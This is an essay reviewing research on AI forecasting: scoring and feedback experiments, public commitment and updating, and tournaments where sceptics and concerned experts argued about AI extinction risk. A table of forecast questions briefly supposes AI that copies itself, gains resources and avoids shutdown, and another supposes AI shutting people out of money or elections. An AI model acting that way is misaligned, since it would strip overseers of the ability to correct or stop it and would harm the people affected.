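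The political forecasting contest is a harder test, and a season of feedback alone seems to have done little there. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared newcomers with returning forecasters. Forecasters could see their score and their rank within their group. In the second season, returning forecasters without training had an average Brier score of 0.39 on the 0 to 2 scale, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third season they did slightly worse than newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33. Previous experience had no significant benefit in any season.

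Returning forecasters weren't chosen at random, so this comparison is weaker than an experiment. Some of the third season's newcomers had already forecast for rival teams. The organisers had also moved the best 2% of each group into special teams, but given how much scores varied, removing them would have worsened the average by only about 1%, too little to hide a large gain.

Training had a clearer effect. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people to take a short online course or not, and both groups could see their own scores. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, update in proportion to the evidence and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination.

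| Season | Untrained (0 to 2) | Trained (0 to 2) | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% or 11%, depending on the course |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6% to 11% from less than an hour of training, although their figure for the second season is 12%. They counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a season, so the gain applies to people who kept forecasting.

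The evidence is less clear on which part of the course helped. In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparison with similar past events were the most accurate. Those that mentioned a post-mortem, meaning a review of an earlier forecast, were the least accurate, perhaps because people usually hold post-mortems after getting something wrong. Although the course recommended post-mortems, forecasters mentioned them in only 88 of 6,714 explanations, or about 1%, which suggests that advice alone leads few people to review their forecasts.

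People who updated each forecast more often were more accurate in all four seasons. Chang and colleagues treat this as a sign that focused practice helps. Such practice may help, but frequent updating also raises accuracy directly, because the score covers every day a question is open.

Mellers and colleagues analysed the tournament's first two seasons in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), and they credited training, teaming and tracking with improving forecasts. Teaming let people share information and argue about their reasons. Tracking meant using scores to pick the top 2% of forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, and putting them together in elite teams. Choosing people this way can improve a group's forecasts even if no individual learns from being scored.

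Moore and colleagues found that as information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, so forecasters who were fairly well calibrated stayed that way. Training made them less overconfident. But people in the contest could generally see their scores, so we can't tell from this whether scoring kept them calibrated. They were also only about two points too confident on average, so they had little overconfidence to correct.

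Being scored for a season therefore seems to produce little lasting skill, although forecasters held accountable for outcomes did well during the season in which they were judged. Both could be true if scores mostly keep people attentive, in which case a forecaster who stopped keeping score would lose most of the benefit. Researchers could test this by scoring people for a season, stopping, and checking whether their forecasts got worse.

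### Prizes and audiences

The evidence on incentives is thin. The contest paid people up to $250 in gift certificates for answering enough questions, regardless of how accurate their answers were, so the reward for being right was a higher rank and perhaps promotion to an elite team. In Sluga's phone experiment, the chance of a bonus depended on accuracy for one group and on the quality of a written argument for the other, so the groups differed in both incentive and accountability. Sluga also cites a review of financial incentives by Camerer and Hogarth, who knew of no replicated study in which higher incentives alone had made irrational choices disappear. Money may still help in a prediction market, where it also gives accurate traders more influence over the price.

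The contest was a poor test of whether being seen by others improves forecasts. Teammates shared their forecasts and did better than people working alone, but they also shared information, which could explain the difference. The outside readers saw explanations without names. Nobody in these comparisons had to publish a forecast under their own name and return to it a year later.

Philip Tetlock, one of the psychologists behind the contest, said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability can help only when people respect the audience, do not know its views, and do not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. People who know an audience's views tend to move towards them. Sluga gives the example of managers who have to answer to the staff they assess and often rate them higher than they deserve.

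Most people who publish AI forecasts know roughly what their readers expect, and many have earlier statements to defend, so their situation is quite far from the one Tetlock recommends. Being judged by someone whose opinion they don't know would bring them a little closer to it.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, show that many other details could matter, such as whether an intelligence analyst answers to colleagues or superiors, and whether those people are friendly or hostile. One experiment can test only a few such arrangements. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, since they had only one chance to design each type of accountability.

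### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments included questions about AI, so applying their results to AI means assuming that it resembles politics, phones or bugs in the ways that matter for forecasting.

The contest differs most from public AI predictions in feedback. In the contest, an outcome-accountable forecaster received about 30 accuracy scores in ten months. Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 all settle by the end of the year, but many other AI questions take several years. Chang and colleagues think their results apply best to forecasts about one to two years ahead.

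A forecaster could get more feedback by adding small questions that settle every month, such as the next score on a benchmark or the date of a release. If Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results apply here, this would quickly improve calibration on such questions but might not improve it on other kinds.

It is also unclear whether forecasting AI is more like the stable tasks or the changing ones. On benchmarks, extending the recent trend has been hard to beat, so a forecaster judged on following that method might do well. Famous mathematical problems offered no such trend to extend. The better kind of accountability may therefore depend on the question.

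The effect of feedback would be fairly easy to test, because the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already makes forecasts every month. The organisers could send regular scores to a randomly chosen half of the panel and check after a year or two whether that half had become more accurate or better calibrated than the rest. To test the effect of an audience, they could publish some members' forecasts under their names and keep the others anonymous.

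## Does committing in public open minds or harden them?

Forecasters can become more accurate without becoming more willing to change their minds about what they care about most. Some psychologists expect public, scored forecasts to make people more open, because a clearly wrong forecast is hard to ignore. Others expect forecasters to defend whatever they have said publicly. Some experiments support each view, but almost none of them studied people who published forecasts under their own names.

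### Months of forecasting, milder politics

A forecaster who gives a number and a date may soon be visibly wrong, and each further mistake adds to the pressure to reconsider. Tetlock and colleagues therefore suspected in 2014 that joining a forecasting tournament would teach people in polarised debates to make more careful claims.

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested this in a forecasting tournament on American politics, which Harford (2018) describes in *Why good forecasters become better people*. They randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast for months and others to make no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the US was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters reported more moderate views in several policy areas than the other group, and they thought their political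 opponents were less extreme.

The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* groups tournaments with other exercises that make people humbler about what they know. One is explaining how something works. Harford's example is a flush toilet, which most people think they understand until they try to explain it. In later studies, people who tried to explain how a policy worked became more moderate about it. Forecasting may have a similar effect, because a forecaster has to imagine how the less likely outcome could happen.

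Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing forecasters with everyone else, but the abstract and Harford's account give the direction of the change but not its size. Good Judgment, the superforecasting company, says that the tournament lasted two years and that the moderate views belonged to people who "actively engaged" in it. If the analysis left out those who lost interest, the two groups may no longer have been comparable, since people patient enough to forecast for months may be unusual in other ways. Moderate views are also not necessarily more accurate. The experiment tested forecasting as a whole, so it can't show whether being scored or being seen contributed to the result.

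Humility could also be more a cause of good forecasting than a consequence of it. *Predicting progress*, a three-year study of 520 people who forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels, found that those who recognised the limits of their knowledge updated more often and were more accurate. Thinking in probabilities doesn't seem to be enough to make someone humble. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo found that people were humbler about the political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as simply true or false. But people who held more of their beliefs as probabilities were not humbler in general.

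### Teammates who agree

If tournaments open minds by exposing people to other views, more varied teammates should help. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this with 518 members of the public. They forecast figures on the climate, the economy and war, then saw the forecasts and reasons of five fictitious teammates and could revise their own. Chen had adapted the teammates' answers from those of real experts, and randomly assigned each person to a team whose members gave either similar reasons or very different ones.

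People with similar teammates revised 9.7% of their forecasts, compared with 6.7% for those with diverse teammates. Neither kind of team made forecasts significantly more accurate. Afterwards, people with similar teammates felt warmer towards conservatives than those with diverse teammates did (46 compared with 40, on a scale of 0 to 100). The differences for liberals and moderates were smaller but in the same direction.

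Chen's test overstates the certainty of the difference in revisions because it treated every forecast as independent, although each person submitted up to nine. Chen measured warmth only at the end, so diverse teams may have lowered it or similar teams may have raised it. Still, five people who agree are plausibly easier to follow than five who contradict one another. If so, frequent updating can reflect conformity as much as an open mind. *Predicting progress*, which appears to cover the same tournament over its full three years, also found that seeing diverse forecasts did not improve accuracy.

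### Writing an answer down

The classic experiment on commitment appears in Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Students judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after seeing what they believed were other students' answers. On 24 trials those answers were wrong. Before seeing the others' answers, some students wrote down their own in one of several ways.

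| What students did before seeing the others' answers | Share of trials on which they gave a wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote nothing | 25% |
| Wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial | 16% |
| Wrote on paper that they would throw away | 6% |
| Wrote on paper, signed it and expected to hand it in | 6% |

Students who wrote their answers on an ordinary sheet of paper were much harder to sway, and having an audience did not add to this effect. Resisting the group helped in this experiment because the group was wrong and the students could see the right answer for themselves. Forecasters who disagree with a group rarely know which side is right.

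In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division $8 million to $9 million.

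Responsibility alone was enough to make students put more into a failing plan. In a later version of the experiment by Frederick Fox and Staw, students also learned that their job was insecure, that the board of directors had resisted their plan, or both, and each kind of pressure led them to put in more. Their situation was closer to that of someone who has staked a reputation on a forecast in front of sceptical readers. But the students were playing a role, and continuing to fund a project differs from continuing to believe in it.

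People seem more willing to revise their political beliefs than these experiments might suggest. *Confronting core issues* cites recent studies in which people rarely hardened their views when challenged. One study examined more than 50 political claims and found that corrections generally made beliefs more accurate. But most people in such studies had not publicly endorsed the claim beforehand, so the studies are better evidence of how people react to being contradicted than of how they react to having to back down.

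### Seven ways to explain a miss

Forecasters who don't want to back down can defend a missed prediction in many ways. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and asked many of them about their misses. He catalogued seven defences, including the "almost" and "eventually" defences described earlier. The examples here are invented.

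| Defence | How it might sound about AI | What to settle beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed companies would keep building bigger models" | Whether the forecast is void without them |
| Something outside intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the chip shortage" | That the probability includes such shocks |
| It almost happened | "It was one problem short" | The threshold, and that narrow hits get the same scrutiny |
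| It will happen later | "I was only off by a year" | A probability for each of several dates |
| It was unpredictable | "AI is too chaotic to forecast" | A rival forecast to compare with |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late" | A probability kept apart from the advice |
| An unlikely thing happened | "I did say there was a 20% chance" | How many such misses are too many |

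Any of these can be true. Their use is suspicious mainly because experts whose forecasts had failed found them more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had come true, even though a forecast can just as easily come true narrowly or by luck.

Tetlock also had a way to measure how far experts should have moved. Before the outcome was known, he asked some of them how likely it was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if the main rival view was. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of their own view, which gives an event a 30% chance, while the rival view gives it 90%. If the event happens, their confidence should fall to

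0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57%

Experts who turned out to be wrong generally changed their views much less than their own earlier estimates implied they should. They had no public audience, because Tetlock had promised anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

### Standing out and fitting in

An audience can also distort a forecast before anyone publishes it. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who care about their reputations. Suppose public information points to a year-end benchmark score of 50, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 60. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 55.

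Now suppose the forecaster enters a contest with a great many rivals, and only the closest forecast wins. It pays to choose a number that is likely to be right and that few others have chosen. If all the rivals are honest, their forecasts crowd towards 50, and the forecaster does best by saying 60. If the rivals all ignore the public information and state their private evidence, the crowding disappears and 55 is best again. The contest settles in between, where every forecaster gives their private evidence a weight of

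w = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

Here ν is the precision of the public information and τ that of the private evidence. When they are equal, w is about 0.62 instead of the 0.5 used in an honest forecast, so the forecaster predicts 56.2. The exaggeration is small in this example, but everyone in the contest exaggerates, so their forecasts vary more than their beliefs.

A forecaster who mainly wants to seem well informed has the opposite temptation. An audience that expects honesty will hear "55" and infer that the private evidence pointed to 60. But the forecaster expects the result to be about 55, which would make that evidence look poor. Saying 52.5 makes the evidence seem to have pointed to 55. Forecasters therefore shift their forecasts towards the public view. Once the audience realises this, it can no longer take the numbers literally and learns only roughly what the forecasters know.

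A proper scoring rule removes both temptations if people care only about their own score. A leaderboard brings back the temptation to exaggerate, because coming first usually takes luck as well as skill, and bold forecasts are more likely to be the luckiest. Among people who write about AI, someone trying to attract readers has a reason to exaggerate, while someone who depends on colleagues' respect has a reason to stay close to those colleagues' views.

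### The forecasts people remember

Readers also see a selection of forecasts. Harford remarks that forecasters can "milk a spectacular success for years" while everyone forgets the failures. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and later mentions 80% of their successes but only 20% of their failures. The share of successes among the forecasts they mention is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%

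A track record can mislead even when nobody has lied. If a thousand people each guess at random on ten even-odds questions, at least one of them will probably get all ten right, and that person is the most likely to start publishing predictions.

Yudkowsky had written scornfully of people who slowly update towards positions he reached years earlier. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post by the user Jotto999 on the forum LessWrong, objects that he had no scored record against which readers could check such a claim, and adds that he could build one on sites such as Metaculus.

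Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he warned about AI in public long before it was fashionable, and that a forecasting site is a poor place to test claims about events that happen once. They can also now cite the Olympiad bet, though it earned him only one bit. Old warnings deserve some credit when they are clear and easy to find, but it is hard to say how much without also counting the warnings that did not come true. Publishing every forecast before the outcome prevents selective memory, but people can still choose questions they expect to do well on.

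### Four months of argument about AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to directly testing whether forecasters can change one another's minds about AI. For four months in 2022, superforecasters and experts explained their probabilities in writing and argued in teams. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

The two groups were still far apart at the end. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group substantially changed the other's views.

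Forecasts moved somewhat within the groups. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread of forecasts for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts. On whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI exists, the spread shrank by 42% among superforecasters and grew by 207% among experts. The experts' figures are fragile, since only nine of them answered the first question and five the second. The superforecasters' convergence is better established, but agreeing more with one another doesn't show that their forecasts became more accurate.

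That may have been partly due to the scoring. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. *Research summary prediction polling* describes an earlier study of this method, in which forecasters scored this way did as well on questions that could be checked as forecasters scored on the outcomes. But only 12 of the 19 participants who answered a survey after a second experiment said they had always reported exactly what they believed. Some of the others had given the number they expected the other team to give. This is the same pull towards the crowd as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.

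Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Disagreement about the long run could also explain the pattern in their forecasts, but their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without some bias.

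Participants offered more practical explanations in comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One blamed strong team identities. Another had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complaining that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. His main success was with someone who thought an AI could not understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

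### A smaller group and more time

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in spring 2023 in which the organisers fixed several of these problems. Eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks on one question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They had video calls as well as written discussions. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

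The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, the gap narrowed by a fifth. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end, so the gap shrank from 8.4 bits to 7.7, or by about 8%. Not all of the narrowing came from persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

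Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what has happened to other species since humans arrived. A forecaster can lose an argument about AI and still hold assumptions like these.

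It also isn't obvious who should have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the groups in the original tournament were about equally accurate overall on the short-range questions. People who keep their views after hearing good arguments on both sides aren't necessarily being stubborn.

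Scott Alexander only read about the original tournament, but he changed his estimate more than most of its participants did. He had publicly put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he lowered it to 20–25% because the forecasters' estimates were so much lower. So publishing an estimate doesn't always stop someone from revising it. But he stayed well above the experts' 3%, and he joked that he was following the forecasters' example by refusing to update.

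Scientists who have run joint experiments with their opponents report more mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory worked and when their rival's did. Those collaborations produced new data within a few years, which the AI debates could not do.

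### What tips the balance

Scoring probabilities seems to help when the scores come soon. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, with no public ranking to worry about, and could explain away their misses. The forecasters in Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes's tournament saw their questions settled over months. A probability for 2100 looks just as precise, but the score will come too late for the forecaster to have to explain a miss.

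Someone with a hundred forecasts on record can get one wrong without much embarrassment, and regular small losses remind them how often they are wrong. But McCluskey's experience suggests that having many questions leaves too little time to settle any one disagreement. A forecaster could use a long list for practice and scoring, and argue about only one or two cruxes.

Tetlock's advice to answer to an audience with unknown views is the hardest to follow in the AI debate, where most people know which side their readers are on. In the follow-up, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is new evidence. But if everyone waits for their peers, a group can keep its position long after most members have privately begun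 to doubt it.

However, people can stick to their positions even without an audience. One participant in the original tournament described teammates as mostly anonymous usernames, and positions there barely moved. Deutsch and Gerard's students became just as committed by writing on paper that nobody else would read. Keeping forecasts private is therefore unlikely to stop people from becoming attached to them, and it loses the benefit of a record others can check.

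Having people commit to a rule for changing their minds may work better. The wish to be consistent, which Christiano thought had helped keep his Olympiad forecast too low, would then favour updating. Someone who has announced that a certain result would move them from 25% to 40% would break their word by staying at 25% after that result. Christiano made that promise in 2022, but nobody seems to have tested in an experiment whether such promises work.

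## Does a good short-range record count for anything on long-range AI forecasts?

Christiano promised to update a belief about 2040 based on a contest that would settle within four years. Most forecasters don't state a link between their short-range and long-range forecasts. When they predict next year's benchmark results well, readers have to decide for themselves how far to trust them on when AI will outperform people at everything, or whether it will cause a catastrophe. Neither question has been settled, so nobody has a record on them.

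### Ninety-five old predictions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will score above 90% on the MMLU exam by a given year but badly calibrated on when it will match humans in general intelligence. They also find no empirical basis for giving AI researchers' knowledge of the subject more weight than superforecasters' skill at forecasting, or the reverse.

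In a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This gave readers no reason to prefer an expert's date to anyone else's, though it didn't prove the experts wrong, because some of their dates were still to come. Most early predictions were informal and had vague targets, so they may be a poor guide to what careful forecasters can do with written probabilities.

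Larger and more careful surveys have not produced stable dates either. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, a shift of 48 years. A group whose answer changes that much in a year can't have known much about the date, however well it understood current AI.

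### What ten right forecasts are worth

Suppose an onlooker gives equal weight to two views of AI. The fast-progress view gives an event an 80% chance and the slow-progress view gives it 50%. If the event happens, it multiplies the odds in favour of the fast view by

0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

If ten independent events like this all happened, they would multiply the odds by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. The onlooker's confidence in the fast view would rise from 50% to 99%.

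But if a single breakthrough decides all ten, so that either all of them happen or none does, they count as one event and the odds move by only 1.6. Real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose each event has a 95% chance if AI research goes through a good spell and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The fast view puts the chance of a good spell at 80% and the slow view at 40%, which again works out at 80% and 50% for any one event. If all ten happen, the odds move by

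(0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.2¹⁰) / (0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 2

One event would have moved the odds by a factor of 1.6, so the other nine add very little. A hundred more wouldn't help, because they could only confirm that there was a good spell, and a good spell is only twice as likely if the fast view is right. Ten hits spread over several years, with different causes, would be much better evidence than ten hits in one good year.

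### From benchmarks to the world

People who were certain about future benchmark scores could still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil. When they discussed the question in public, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much progress towards an AI that can do everything they think a higher benchmark score shows.

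Two people can forecast benchmarks equally well and disagree more about AGI once the results are in. In an invented example, both see a 50% chance that benchmark scores will rise fast. The first gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance if they do and 20% if they don't, or 45% overall. The second thinks benchmarks miss most of what matters and says 15% and 10%, or 12.5% overall. If scores then indisputably rise fast, their AGI forecasts become 70% and 15%, and the gap between them grows from 32.5 to 55 percentage points.

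In the AI Digest survey on 2025, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. That year's results are therefore almost no help in deciding which group's dates to trust.

Epoch AI also points out that the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little parallel work, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. An AI could therefore do very well on the test without being able to automate AI research. For a similar reason, Cotra did not raise her odds of extreme events just because AI had done some easily specified tasks early. However, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even people with short timelines expected, which is hard to explain if AI has improved only on tests.

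### What near-term results can rule out

Christiano and Yudkowsky found few bets partly because they expected much the same from the next few years. When two people make the same prediction, the outcome can't show which of them is right, but it can be strong evidence against someone who expected something else. Suppose a third person thinks current methods are about to stall and gives 5% to an event that both of the others put at 80%. If it happens, the odds shift by a factor of 16 against the third person. Correlation between events doesn't weaken this evidence much, because a single event is enough to shift the odds that far.

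How much someone who expected AGI to take a long time should concede depends on their reasons. If they thought language models would never do serious mathematics, the 2026 proofs removed that reason. They can accept the proofs and keep their forecast date if their reason was that robots are hard to build or that companies are slow to reorganise.

Very short timelines are the easiest to test because their dates arrive soonest. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and Erdil put it at 6%. If AGI arrives in time, the odds will shift towards Kokotajlo by a factor of about 8. If it doesn't, they will shift towards Erdil by a factor of 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.9. Early AGI would count heavily against someone with a median of 2060, but its absence wouldn't count against them for decades.

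### Looking for questions that settle by 2030

Few short-range questions were written to help settle a long-range disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI looked for such questions. They wanted questions, usually resolved by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

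Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. They turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes and four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. Those two numbers, with the participant's overall estimate, fix the remaining one. Someone who puts catastrophe at 20%, the event at 35%, and catastrophe at 28% if the event happens must put it at

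(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

if the event doesn't happen. On the log score, this person can expect to gain 0.015 bits from learning whether the event happens. Learning whether the catastrophe itself happens would be worth 0.72 bits, so the question removes about 2% of their uncertainty. That was enough to rank near the top for the concerned group.

The table gives the median answers for four of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't add up exactly.

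| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
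| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

The question about METR did the most to bring the two sides together, but the effect was small. For a typical pair, one from each side, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of this narrowing comes from the case where METR finds nothing, which would make the concerned participant a little less worried. A positive finding would raise that participant's estimate from 22.9% to 30.5% and leave the sceptic's at about 0.2%. The question about safety researchers was the most informative for the concerned group, but it would probably push the groups further apart because the sceptics wouldn't change their estimates at all.

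The mathematics question looks set to resolve as "yes". It covers the then-unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, including Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI solved in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved that November. A panel still has to rule on whether AI supplied the key ideas. If it rules that AI did, the sceptics will score one bit better than the concerned group, because they gave the event twice the probability. But by the groups' own figures, a "yes" should barely change the sceptics' views, and should leave the concerned group slightly less worried than a "no" would. Few forecasters expected either result by 2026, but both have little bearing on the two groups' disagreement.

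One reason is that the groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become, but disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Members of both groups could therefore forecast AI progress perfectly until 2030 and still disagree by four centuries about when that displacement would happen. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

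### Can people predict their own updates?

All of this assumes that people know how they would react to an event, and some evidence suggests they don't. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Presumably some came to think that the disasters would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet some lowered them during the project partly because policymakers were paying more attention.

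Better questions may still help. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then compared some of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

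Even with a ninefold advantage, the new questions would reduce uncertainty only slightly. The best of those for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut many people in some country out of their money, a national election or the internet. Knowing the answer would remove 3.6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. These figures come from only eight people's estimates of how they would react, and nobody can check until 2030 whether they update as they expected.

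One of the better questions was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Revenue is easy to measure, and forecasters underestimated it more than anything else in 2025, so it may be a good place for someone with a personal record to start.

### Paying for a forecast about 2100

Forecasters also need a reason to take distant questions seriously. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments work poorly for such questions because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

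Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, avoids the wait for outcomes but can penalize honesty. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, expects the others' median to be 2%, and loses points equal to the squared gap from that median. The forecaster would expect to lose 0.0064 points by answering 10% and none by answering 2%. An honest answer is the best strategy only if the forecaster expects the others to weigh the evidence in the same way, so someone who knows something unusual has the strongest reason to keep quiet about it.

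Organisers could instead ask forecasters to predict what a well-informed panel will say in 2030 about 2100, and pay them in 2030 if they were right. The panel would have several more years of evidence, and forecasters would get their money while they could still use it. But this would also reward forecasters for anticipating the panel's mistakes.

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, and they can check this without waiting for anyone else. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If they think that increase is more likely, they should raise their estimate now.

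### One year and twenty-five years

There is little evidence from other fields on whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. Most research on forecasting covers political events up to two years ahead. A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues of slow-moving variables in world politics found that experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some kinds of question even over 25 years, although they were much less accurate than over two years or less. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of quantities that change slowly, but AI's abilities have changed quickly. The study also measured experts as a group, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best at two years were still the best at 25.

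Computer chips followed Moore's law, a forecast of steady improvement, for decades, but forecasting skill alone probably doesn't explain that success. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew that any company that didn't keep pace would fall behind. AI forecasts may also influence their own outcomes, by attracting money and talent or prompting governments to slow AI development.

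The most direct evidence on AI comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. So a reader can't simply adopt the view of good short-range forecasters on extinction, because they disagree with each other. The result doesn't show whether the more accurate forecasters will also be more accurate about the long run. With only 38 questions, luck could also hide a weak relationship.

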